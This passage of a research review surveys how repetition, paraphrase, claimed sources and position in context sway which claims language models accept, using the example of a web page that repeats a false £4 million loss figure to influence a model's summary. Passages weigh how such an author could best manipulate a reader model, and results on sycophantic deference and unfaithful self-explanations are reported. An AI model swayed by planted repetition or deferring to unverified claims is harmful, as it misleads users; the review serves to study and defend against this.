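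The example is much simpler than a real model, where the same copies compete for attention in every head and layer, so the original answer's lead changes too. Showing that the whole network's behavior is bounded takes a longer argument.

### A thousand copies and the convergence theorem

*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides a theorem about repeated text. The input consists of a question, N copies of a sentence that asserts an answer, and the cue "Answer:". For example, one question asks how many months a certain US senator served before he died, and the repeated sentence is "'Five' is true." The theorem is that, as N increases, the vector at the end of the input, from which the model computes its logits, converges to a fixed limit.

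The proof goes through the network one layer at a time.

1. The score between the end of the input and a token in one of the copies depends on their vectors and on the distance between them. Many models represent distance with rotary position embedding, which rotates the vectors by an angle that depends on position. As the distance grows, the score therefore swings up and down like a sum of waves, but always within fixed limits.

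2. In the first layer, every copy starts with identical vectors. Over many copies the swings average out, so each further copy adds about the same amount A to the total weight and about the same amount B to the weighted sum of information. Let c and C be the contributions of all the text outside the copies. The head's output is then roughly

   output(N) = (C + N·B) / (c + N·A)

   As N grows, c and C matter less and less, and the output approaches B/A.

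3. The other operations in the layer turn small changes in their input into small changes in their output. The result of the whole layer therefore settles as well.

4. After the first layer, the copies no longer have identical vectors, because different amounts of text come before them. But all the late copies follow a long run of earlier copies, so their vectors become nearly identical.

5. The same reasoning then applies to the next layer with a small error, and so on to the last. If the final vector converges, the logits and the probabilities do too.

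To see whether repetition changes the answer, Hu and colleagues look at the gap between two logits:

g(N) = z(asserted answer) − z(original answer)

The original answer is the one the model gives without the copies. Since the logits converge, g(N) approaches a limit. If the limit is positive, the asserted answer overtakes the original after enough copies and stays ahead. If the limit is negative, the original answer is ahead once N is large enough, and adding more copies won't change that.

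The theorem assumes that the model attends only to earlier text, gets information about position only from rotary position embedding, and runs without randomness. It also assumes bounded vectors and an infinite context window. Real windows are finite, so the theorem describes a trend and doesn't guarantee that a model gets close to its limit before the window is full.

It also leaves open whether the model's answer could change temporarily at a small number of copies, even when the limit is negative. In Wang's curves, the word's probability in Qwen2.5-14B was more than three times higher at 3 copies than at 30. An author who wants to influence a model might therefore do better with a few copies than with a thousand.

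In the limit, the final vector depends only on the repeated sentence and the cue after it, not on the question. The question is part of the text outside the copies, so its contribution vanishes in step 2. The question's contribution to the late copies also vanishes, layer after layer. Hu and colleagues don't draw this consequence and describe the limit as dependent on the question. Limits can still differ between questions, because the repeated sentences and the pairs of answers differ.

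If this is right, a correct answer that survives 1,000 copies may do so because 1,000 is still far from infinity. Attention weights are exponentials of scores, so a token that scores 10 higher than others gets as much weight as about 22,000 of them. In some heads, a few words of the question could therefore keep a substantial share of the attention weight despite a very large number of copies.

### How well the theorem predicts changed answers

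Hu and colleagues tested six open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, mostly on short factual questions. They checked whether the models' internal states had settled at 1,000 copies. At least 87% of layers had settled in every model and question set by their loosest criterion, but the range was 34% to 95% by their strictest, so some models were still drifting slightly.

They then estimated the limit of g for each question and used its sign to predict whether the asserted answer would overtake the original. The table shows how often the prediction was correct, averaged over the six models.

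| Original answer → asserted answer | 500 copies | 750 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → a different wrong answer | 85.5% | 85.7% | 86.1% |
| Right → wrong | 82.6% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| Wrong → right | 80.8% | 79.9% | 82.2% |

These figures are less impressive than they look because the estimate uses the model's internal vectors from a run that already contains the large number of copies. It therefore checks the approximation but doesn't predict the effect of a thousand copies from a few.

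Hu and colleagues also don't compare their predictions with a baseline. Besides accuracy, they report F1, which combines the share of predicted changes that were real with the share of real changes that the method predicted. If F1 treats a changed answer as the positive case, the two scores together show how many unchanged answers the method predicted correctly. In five of the six models, these make up less than a tenth of the questions in every test, so a rule that always predicted a change would have scored about as well.

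By the same arithmetic, 1,000 copies of a wrong answer pushed it ahead of the correct one in at least three quarters of the questions in those five models. In the sixth model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correct answer stayed ahead in at least half of them. Most of the evidence that some answers resist heavy repetition therefore comes from one small model.

The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are also odd. When the copies asserted the right answer, the method correctly predicted a change in only about 5% of questions at 750 copies, but in about 99% at 1,000. A model that had nearly reached its limit at 750 copies shouldn't show such a jump, so either this model was still far from its limit or the figures contain an error.

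The theory is more convincing than the predictions. A weighted average is bounded, and the proof shows how that carries through a whole network. It doesn't establish how often a correct answer withstands repetition in practice. For most of these models, that seems not to happen very often, at least when the copies come right before the answer and nothing in the context contradicts them.

### Long runs of a single token

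Convergence matters most for long runs of one token. If the final vector hardly changes between 1,000 and 1,001 copies, limited numerical precision may make the two inputs indistinguishable. Wang, Barbero and colleagues (2024) proved that a model's internal representations collapse on repeated input. Yona and colleagues (2025) linked a related failure, repeated-token divergence, to attention sinks, which are positions that collect a disproportionate share of attention. Long runs of one token are rare in ordinary documents, and a paragraph that appears five times is a much milder case.

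### From repeated words to repeated paragraphs

The rest of the bridge page is as long as 14 copies of the repeated paragraph. If all tokens had equal scores, 14 copies would therefore get half of a head's attention, and 140 would get 91%. Even then, the share of attention would not by itself determine what the summary says.

An extractor that ignores styling passes on four copies of the paragraph, which is close to the number at which the word's probability peaked in several of Wang's models. This doesn't show that four is the best number for a paragraph, because Wang repeated isolated nouns with nothing between them and measured the result a few words later. The copies on the bridge page may be far apart, and a summary may begin hundreds of tokens after the last one.

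The effect of paraphrases is even harder to judge. Wang's related words barely raised the probability of the target word, which suggests that rewording removes most of the lexical boost. But five different paragraphs about lost trade could all contain the figure of £4 million, and they would also resemble separate reports of the same fact. Hu and colleagues' proof doesn't cover paraphrases because it relies on exact copies with identical starting vectors.

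None of these experiments repeated a command that a stranger had placed in a document, so they also can't show whether a model is more likely to follow such a command when it appears five times instead of once. Hu and colleagues used sentences that assert an answer, and Wang used nouns, which assert nothing. Leviathan and colleagues did repeat instructions, but these were the user's own, such as a request to reply with one letter.

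Wang's experiments and those of Hu and colleagues are also limited to models with at most 14 billion parameters, and both groups read off the next token without letting the model reason first. Leviathan and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning could matter a lot. A model that restates the question before answering puts a new copy of it after all the copies of the claim, so the question is no longer what Hu and colleagues describe, a fixed piece of text at the far end of a growing input.

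## Does a model treat a repeated claim as better supported?

A repeated claim deserves more belief only if the repetition brings new evidence. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds after a report = odds before it × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

Suppose a news report of a £4 million loss is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the odds start even, one report makes them 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A second, independent report makes them 9 to 1, or 90%. But once the first report exists, a copy of it is just as likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, so the copy leaves the probability at 75%. A reader who mistook the five copies on the bridge page for five independent reports would reach 243 to 1, or 99.6%. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) illustrates this mistake with Wittgenstein's example of a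 man who checks a doubtful newspaper story by buying a second copy of the paper.

In many real cases, sources are only partly independent. Suppose each of two websites gets such claims right 75% of the time, but there is a 50% chance that the second site copied the first. The second site then repeats the claim with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 if it is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.4, so the second report raises the odds that the claim is true from 3 to 1 to 4.2 to 1, or 81%.

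A model usually has to infer from the text alone how independent two reports are. Identical wording is a strong sign of copying, so a model could in principle give the copies less weight.

### Copies and sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models treat a repeated claim as better supported. They used 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each input contained two tables that disagreed about one detail of the same fictional person, place or other entity. In one example, one table gave Sarah Kim's birth date as 15 October 1986 and the other gave 14 August 1987, and the model had to choose between the dates by answering A or B.

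There were 7,440 such pairs. The entities are invented, so the models could not have learned the answers in training, and the researchers chose alternatives that were about equally plausible. They also presented every pair in both orders, because many of the models tend to choose an answer because of its position.

To measure the effect of a source, Schuster and colleagues compared the probability of an answer with and without source labels:

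source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

For example, if the labels raise the probability of A from 50% to 65%, the preference is 15 percentage points in favour of A's source.

All the models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals (named people or social media users). Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also preferred newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers. The preference for higher circulation disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article numbers, so the models weren't just favouring large numbers.

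The researchers then put a government agency against social media users and strengthened the social media side in three ways. The last column shows how many percentage points each change moved the average source preference, compared with one user and one table.

| Social media side | Users named | Copies of the table | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
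| Two users named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

When the table appeared twice, all 13 models came to prefer the social media answer, even when both copies came from the same user. When the table appeared once with two users named above it, the models still preferred the government's answer.

Schuster and colleagues distinguished two biases. Majority bias is a preference for a claim because more sources state it, and repetition bias is a preference for a claim because its text appears more often. Two users with separate tables add both a source and a copy, so testing only that arrangement couldn't have separated the biases. Of the other two arrangements, one adds only a source and the other adds only a copy. The copy had about five times the effect of the source. When the table already appeared twice, attributing the second copy to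 a different user added only about 4 points.

This is the opposite of what Bayes' rule prescribes. Two users who agree provide the same evidence whether they share a table or have one each, and a second copy of one user's table adds no evidence. Some of the effect may come from dividing the text into separate records, because the copy had its own heading, "Table C".

The models also mostly preferred two copies of a table marked "No source available" over one table with a named source, although they had preferred the named source when each table appeared once. The bias toward the repeated table was even stronger when neither table had a source, so a credible label on the unrepeated table weakens the bias somewhat.

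Repetition decided the answer in these tests, but the two answers were equally plausible and nothing in training favoured either, so the original answer's lead was small and easy to overturn. The bridge page would be similar if it also contained a council estimate of £1 million, since a model is unlikely to have learned anything about the bridge in training. The experiment doesn't show whether two copies would overturn an answer that was much more plausible or strongly favoured by training.

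Schuster and colleagues also point out that they tested only forced choices, without step-by-step reasoning or free-form answers. The ranking of sources mostly stayed the same when they let models choose "Can't be answered". Most models rarely took that option, even though they had little basis for choosing a date. This check covered only source preferences, not repetition.

### Telling a model to ignore repetition

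To reduce repetition bias, Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify which sources supported each option and to assess their credibility, and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the bias but usually didn't restore the original ranking of sources, except in the largest Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which compares models' answers with exact Bayesian ones, found that instructions about sources can also make models discount evidence that isn't a copy and should count. The paper cites earlier work in which statements about sources reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. The reduction is small, since 0.12 moves a probability of 50% by 3 percentage points.

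Training worked much better. Schuster and colleagues made a trainable version of Gemma-3-4B, the student, and kept the original model unchanged as the teacher. They gave the student pairs of inputs that were identical except that one of them repeated a table. Training minimised this loss:

loss = 0.2 · D(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, no repetition) + 0.8 · D(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, repetition)

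D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The larger term trains the student to answer an input containing a repeated table as the teacher would answer it without the repetition. The smaller term keeps the student's other answers close to the teacher's. A short final round of training used only the smaller term.

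The 1,500 training examples involved only newspapers and named people, but the researchers tested the student on government agencies and social media users. They also added an instruction to consider the credibility of sources. In conflicts between a government agency and an unattributed table, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2%, and the student kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government. In conflicts between a government agency and a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

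The method therefore generalises to kinds of source that the student didn't see in training. But the test used only one small model and exact copies of neat tables. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could just delete such duplicates. They argue that real systems need something better, because real duplicates are harder to identify and removing them without regard to their source could discard useful information. They don't know whether the trained behaviour would carry over to more realistic documents.

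### Paraphrases and distinct documents

Exact copies are easy to recognise, but paraphrases can look like separate reports. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compares paraphrases with distinct documents. It uses GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that argue for one side or the other. The models received one relevant paragraph from each document, without its web address or date.

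Naphade recorded a model's answer to a question without any documents, then added up to ten documents that all opposed that answer. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single document written by another language model. The table shows how often the answer flipped and the average number of documents needed when it did.

| Model | Flips with distinct documents | Documents per flip | Flips with paraphrases | Paraphrases per flip |
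|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

In all four models, paraphrases flipped more answers than distinct documents did, but needed more documents on average. The average excludes answers that never flipped, so flipping additional answers after many documents raises it. Suppose that paraphrases had flipped the same 63.7% of Gemini's answers that distinct documents did, and just as quickly. The additional 11.9% that only paraphrases flipped would then have needed an average of 6.5 paraphrases each to bring the overall average for paraphrases to 2.24.

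With one or two documents, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer more often when the documents were distinct than when they were paraphrases. Paraphrases had the larger effect only when more documents were added. With one document, neither condition involves repetition, so any difference must come from the documents themselves, their wording or chance.

Naphade concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus. The data is consistent with that, but there are other possible explanations. GroupQA averages only four or five documents per side of a question, whereas a language model can always write ten paraphrases. If the distinct documents ran out earlier, paraphrases had more chances to flip an answer. The strength of the evidence may also have varied, because the dataset labels about three quarters of its documents as weak. Five paraphrases of a persuasive paragraph might well persuade a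 model more than one persuasive paragraph and four poor ones. These figures come from a random subset of 200 questions, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, although all four are in the same direction.

Opposing evidence in the context reduced the effect. When Naphade started with one document on each side, answers flipped much less often and additional paraphrases lost their effect sooner. Distinct documents now influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, though paraphrases were sometimes still more influential in smaller models. Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, found a large repetition bias when the context included a contradictory table. Their contradictions concerned facts the models had no prior information about, whereas the models already had answers to GroupQA's questions.

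Naphade also reports that larger models change their answers less in response to documents. The trend is plausible, but the reported numbers are inconsistent. The fitted curve implies that the probability of "yes" shifts by about 0.12 on average for a model with 70 billion parameters, but the reported shift for Llama-3.1-70B is 0.0074.

### Reasoning, order and self-reports

Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference in GroupQA, changing the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. But Naphade asked for the reasoning after the model had answered. The model may just justify its answer at that point, particularly since the answer is now part of the context. Reasoning before answering is a different test, and it made a large difference when Leviathan and colleagues doubled whole prompts.

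Document order had a small effect. When a context contained one document that agreed with a model's original answer and one that disagreed, the model was more likely to keep its answer if the agreeing document came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, this order raised the probability of keeping the answer by 3.5%.

Models are also poor at identifying which document influenced them most. Naphade gave Llama-3.1-70B all the documents for each of 200 questions and asked which one would change its decision most if removed. Naphade then removed each document in turn and measured the change. The model chose the right document for only 26% of questions, which is better than the roughly 11% expected from guessing among about nine documents, but still low.

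The test is difficult because several documents often make the same argument, so removing any one of them changes little, and small fluctuations can determine which document counts as most important. Still, a user can't rely on a model's account of why it gave an answer. The models were much better at describing the documents than at explaining their own answers. They detected disagreement between documents about 90% of the time and matched documents to the correct side about 76% of the time.

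### When nothing contradicts the claim

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, found almost no benefit from repetition when every document supported the same correct answer. They again used invented events, and gave four small models one to five documents and a question with a short answer. The documents were either exact copies, paraphrases by a language model, or separately written texts in different genres: news, social media, corporate documents, encyclopaedia entries and blogs.

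The table shows the share of correct answers on 1,900 questions. The last column comes from a separate comparison on about 550 questions, in which the model received a single encyclopaedia entry.

| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres | One encyclopaedia entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% | 84.4% |
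| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% | 84.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% | 82.4% |

Five copies of a document gave no higher accuracy than one, and slightly lower accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B. Paraphrases helped only the smallest model. Adding documents in other genres raised accuracy by 11 to 24 percentage points.

Ross and colleagues tested whether diverse documents help only because one of them contains the exact words of the answer. They removed every document with the answer string or something close to it, which left 252 questions. Llama-3.1-8B still improved from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five genres, compared with 42.9% with five copies. They conclude that the benefit comes from diversity of genre.

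Much of the gain from using five genres may instead come from having one clear document, rather than from agreement between several. The last column of the table shows that, for the three larger models, one encyclopaedia entry worked nearly as well as five genres, or slightly better. Some documents are easier to get an answer from. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with a single document ranged from 61.9% for social media posts to 84.6% for encyclopaedia entries, and a set with all five genres always includes an encyclopaedia entry. This comparison is only rough because the two sets of results use different questions.

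These results are compatible with those of Schuster and colleagues because repetition can affect which claim a model accepts without helping it find an answer. Ross and colleagues measured whether a model can find an answer that nothing disputes, and a model that misses the answer in one document will often miss it in an identical copy. When claims conflict, however, the model has already found two answers and has to choose between them, so even a small boost to one can change the outcome.

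Single paraphrases also did slightly worse than the original documents in all four models. This fits GroupQA, where paraphrases at first had less effect than distinct documents. A model's rewording may make some of the details that made the original useful less clear.

### Partial discounts for copies

Models take some account of copying. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the effect of repeated messages with the effect predicted from a single message. In most models, exact repetitions had much less effect than predicted, which suggests that the models are sensitive to some forms of dependence between messages.

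This is evidence that models don't simply count copies, but a model can discount copies heavily and still give them too much weight. In the example at the start, a copy should leave the probability at 75%. A model that moves to 80% instead of 90% has discounted most of the copy's apparent evidence but still counted some of it twice. Two models that discount copies by different amounts could therefore give different answers in a close conflict.

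The same paper found that models are more likely to adopt an error if it matches a wrong answer they already consider plausible. We would expect this from the earlier arithmetic on logits, because a plausible wrong answer needs a smaller increase in its logit to become the top answer. Experiments that use arbitrary false claims may therefore underestimate how easily a model adopts a plausible one.

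### The comparison with human belief

People also tend to believe repeated statements. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, which Hasher and colleagues reported in 1977. *CogBias* (2026) summarises the later research, including a meta-analysis that found an average effect of half a standard deviation. The effect occurs even for statements that contradict what people know. A common explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

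Schuster and colleagues compare their results to this effect, as does Naphade. The comparison helps describe how models behave but doesn't explain why. In the usual human experiments, people see a statement and later judge it partly from memory, whereas a model has all the copies in its context at once. Neither study looked for anything inside a model that corresponds to ease of processing, and contextual entrainment could produce similar behaviour through a different mechanism.

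Models don't reliably show the human pattern either. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) put repeated claims in a simulated social media feed and asked four models to rate them on truth and other qualities. If repetition raises only the truth rating, the result resembles the illusory truth effect in people. If it raises all the ratings, the model is rating familiar material more highly in general, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect.

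Only Gemma-3-4B showed the truth-specific effect. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated claims higher on everything. Llama-3.1-8B rated them as slightly more true but lower on evaluative qualities, which fits neither account. GPT-5-nano did not rate repeated claims as more true and was mildly sceptical of them. So whether repetition makes a claim seem true depends on the model and the task. The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models belong to the families in which Schuster and colleagues found a strong repetition bias.

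### Who makes the claim, and how it arrives

Like repetition, naming a credible source can make a claim look better supported. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* on much newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. Sycophancy usually means agreeing with users to please them. Shapira and colleagues argue that agreeing with a user's factual mistakes is largely part of a model's more general tendency to revise its answers when new information enters its context.

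The researchers took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added one sentence supporting a wrong option. To make the test harder, they chose the wrong option that another model rated most plausible. The sentence always made the same claim but attributed it to different sources: the user ("I believe the answer is ..."), a friend, a professor, a textbook, or several independent sources that agreed.

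Credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user's belief did, and the user had more influence than a third party without credentials. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer switched to the source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. Models also followed a source more often when told it was correct 90% of the time than when told 50% or 20%.

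Bayes' rule gives a simple standard for the last result. Suppose that the model's own answer has probability q of being right and the source is right with probability p. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over the other options, then

odds of the source's answer against the model's own = p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q

The model should therefore switch only if the source's reliability, p, is greater than the model's confidence in its own answer, q. A model that is 80% sure of its answer should reject a source that is right 50% of the time, because the odds favor the model's answer 4 to 1. It should follow a source that is right 90% of the time, because the odds then favor the source's answer 9 to 4. The models moved in the right direction, but it's hard to tell whether they moved by the right amount because q is usually unknown. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule only as an ideal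 for judging whether an update is warranted, and do not claim that models follow it.

A wrong answer was particularly influential when the model called a lookup tool and the tool returned it, but in most models it was nearly as influential when a user merely said the tool had returned it. Most of the effect seems to come from how the evidence is described, more than from the channel it arrives through. One author can write "several independent reference sources" in a single sentence, and the model has no way to check that the sources exist. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* likewise found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing in the conversation confirms the source.

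The page's author could try to make the £4 million figure look well supported without repeating the paragraph, by adding that three independent economists agree. Shapira and colleagues did not test this on web pages, though. The false claims in their tests came from the user's message or a tool, so the effect might be weaker in an untrusted document.

Their results also suggest that it is hard to reduce the influence of false claims without making models less willing to accept corrections. In one comparison, half the added claims corrected an initially wrong answer and half contradicted a right one. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore looks much more robust to false claims, but it was also much less willing to accept a correction. Prompts that told models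 not to defer to the user reduced both harmful and corrective changes.

Shapira and colleagues found part of the reason in two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, they identified 1,000 of the billions of weights that supported deference to the user, and set them to zero. The models then deferred to users much less and performed about as well as before on general tests. But they also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and tool results, even when these were right. A separate search for weights that supported updating on credible sources found about a third of the same 1,000. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share only some of their weights.

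## Does it matter where a passage stands and how the text is divided into documents?

Position bias is a change in a passage's influence caused only by its position. Many of the models Schuster and colleagues tested had this bias. How the text is divided into documents can also matter, because a search tool may return the same words as one record or as four.

### The lost middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were ones that a search system had ranked as highly relevant. The researchers moved the answer passage to different places in the list and counted how often the reply contained a correct answer. The table shows accuracy with 20 passages.

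| Passage with the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% | 53.7% | 68.6% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 52.2% | 55.3% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.7% | 52.5% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 55.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was most accurate when the answer came first, least accurate when it was in the middle, and more accurate again when it came last, a U-shaped curve. With the answer in the tenth passage it scored 53.8%, below the 56.1% it scored with no passages at all. Position had less effect on the other models. Accuracy varied by less than 5 points for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, and LongChat-13B's was mainly higher when the answer was at the start.

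Models might have learned in training that search results come in order of relevance, which would make the start look more important. Liu and colleagues therefore shuffled the other passages and told the models that the order was random. This slightly reduced the advantage of the start, but the curve kept its shape.

In a simpler task from the same study, the model had to find the value that belonged to a key in a list of up to 300 pairs of random strings. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every length, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. Stating the key both before and after the list made retrieval nearly perfect, probably because the model can then look for the key as it processes the list. But putting the question both before and after the Wikipedia passages hardly changed the curve for that task, so the curve must have another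 cause.

### Finding one fact with newer models

Later experiments found a different pattern. *HELMET* (2024) tested retrieval at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Most models did best when the fact was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start, although some models, including Llama 3, still tended to favour the start.

Training can also remove much of the problem. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the loss of information in the middle of a context to long-context training that does too little to make models treat every position as important. It reports that Mistral-7B largely overcame this loss after training on questions whose answers depended on segments of about 128 tokens somewhere in a context of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

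For the newest models, the evidence is indirect. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two sentences in about 25,000 words of shuffled news articles. Each sentence named a different person as the holder of the same position, such as chief executive of an invented company, and the researchers asked the models who held it. GPT-5.2 failed to give either name in only 2 of 2,400 queries, and GPT-5-mini never failed. Two older, smaller models failed far more often, Mistral-Nemo 1,061 times and Yi-1.5-9B 1,316 times.

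Recent commercial models therefore seem to have little trouble finding a fact in a text of this length. However, a model needed to find only one of the two sentences, so this test could miss a weakness in the middle. And 25,000 words fill only a few percent of a million-token window. Current models could still have a weaker U-shaped curve, particularly with much longer inputs.

### Why models might favour the start or the end

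Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain position bias as a competition between two parts of a model's design.

One is the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Early tokens can then affect a later token directly, and also indirectly through all the tokens in between. Suppose a context has three tokens, and each token divides its attention equally among the positions it can see. In the first layer, the third token takes a third of its information from each position. In the second layer it averages the same three positions, but they now contain mixtures. The first position still consists entirely of the first token, while the second position is half made up of it and the third position is one third made up of it. The first token's share is therefore

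(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 61%

Further layers repeat the process.

| Layers | Share from 1st token | Share from 2nd token | Share from 3rd token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share also approaches 100% when attention is unequal, provided that the model's weights stay within certain limits. The proof relies on softmax never giving a position an attention weight of exactly zero, so the first token keeps contributing through every indirect route.

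The competing part is the position encoding, which tells the model how far apart two tokens are. One kind subtracts a fixed amount m from the attention score for every token of distance, so nearby tokens get more weight. Over several layers, the influence of a token x positions back is then roughly proportional to

C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

Here t is the number of layers minus one. The binomial coefficient C(t + x, x) counts the routes that information can take from the earlier token, and e^(−mx) is the penalty for distance. Influence is greatest at a distance of about

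x* = t / (e^m − 1)

With a penalty of m = 0.1, the most influential token is about 95 positions back in a model with t = 10 layers, and about 285 positions back with t = 30. More layers move the peak towards the start of the context, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end. Rotary position embedding has a similar but much weaker effect, at least if the model relies mainly on the components that rotate slowly.

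This formula has only one peak, so it doesn't produce a U-shaped curve by itself. Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find the right label among eight labelled items. When the answer was equally likely to be at any position in the training examples, deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly, but the curve wasn't U-shaped. A U-shaped curve appeared when the answer in training was always either first or last. Ordinary writing often puts important points at the start and the end, so training on it may give language models a similar bias, but these experiments didn't test that.

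The theory also omits parts of a real model, such as the connections that carry each token's own vector forward from layer to layer, which should slow the drift towards the first token. Some measurements on real models fit the theory. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) found that when a model looked up values in a list, attention weights fell from earlier to later positions, especially in longer contexts. When Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2, the 7-billion-parameter models favoured only the end, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models favoured both ends. The larger models have more layers, so we would expect a stronger pull towards the start, although size may matter for other reasons too.

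### Choosing between passages that disagree

Position can also affect which of several conflicting claims a model prefers, even if it has found them all.

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, varied position and repetition together. They put three incompatible statements about the invented Xaltruvia into about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. For example, the statements might give its capital as Dralveth, Fyrundell or Zequarith. Each statement appeared one, two or five times. The statements were either spread evenly over the whole text or placed at its start, middle or end, where they were consecutive or separated by 5% of the text's length. Kurfalı and Östling recorded which answer had the highest probability in each of eight open models.

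The results are odds ratios, so a value of 5 means that a change makes the odds of choosing a statement five times as high. In the basic arrangement, with all three statements at the start of an unrelated article, five copies of the first statement multiplied its odds by 2.3 (Llama-3.3-70B) to 63 (Llama-3.1-8B). Most of the increase usually came from the second copy. In Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, two copies multiplied the odds by 17.9 and five copies by 21.2. In Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, five copies had a smaller effect than two. This agrees with the earlier finding that extra copies have diminishing returns.

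The results for position are harder to interpret. Kurfalı and Östling report a strong bias towards recent text in their abstract, but reject a general bias of this kind in their discussion. Multiplying their odds ratios for position and layout gives a comparison of the third statement with the first in each layout. In this table, a value above 1 means the model favoured the third statement when each statement appeared once.

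| Model | Consecutive, at the start | Spread evenly | 5% apart, near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.8 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.2 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.5 | 5 | 41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0 | 7 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 6 | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The models differ in which statement they favour when the statements are next to each other at the start. But all eight favour the last statement when it is close to the question and the others are hundreds of words further back, though Llama-3.3-70B does so only slightly. Distance seems to be part of the reason, because Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B favour the first statement when all three are consecutive at the end.

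Two small commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, had the opposite preference. When the statements were evenly spread, both strongly favoured the first one in their written answers. Naphade also found that models give more weight to earlier evidence. The effect of position on conflicting passages therefore varies, and an author who wants to put a claim in the most influential position would need to know which model will read it and what else will be in the context.

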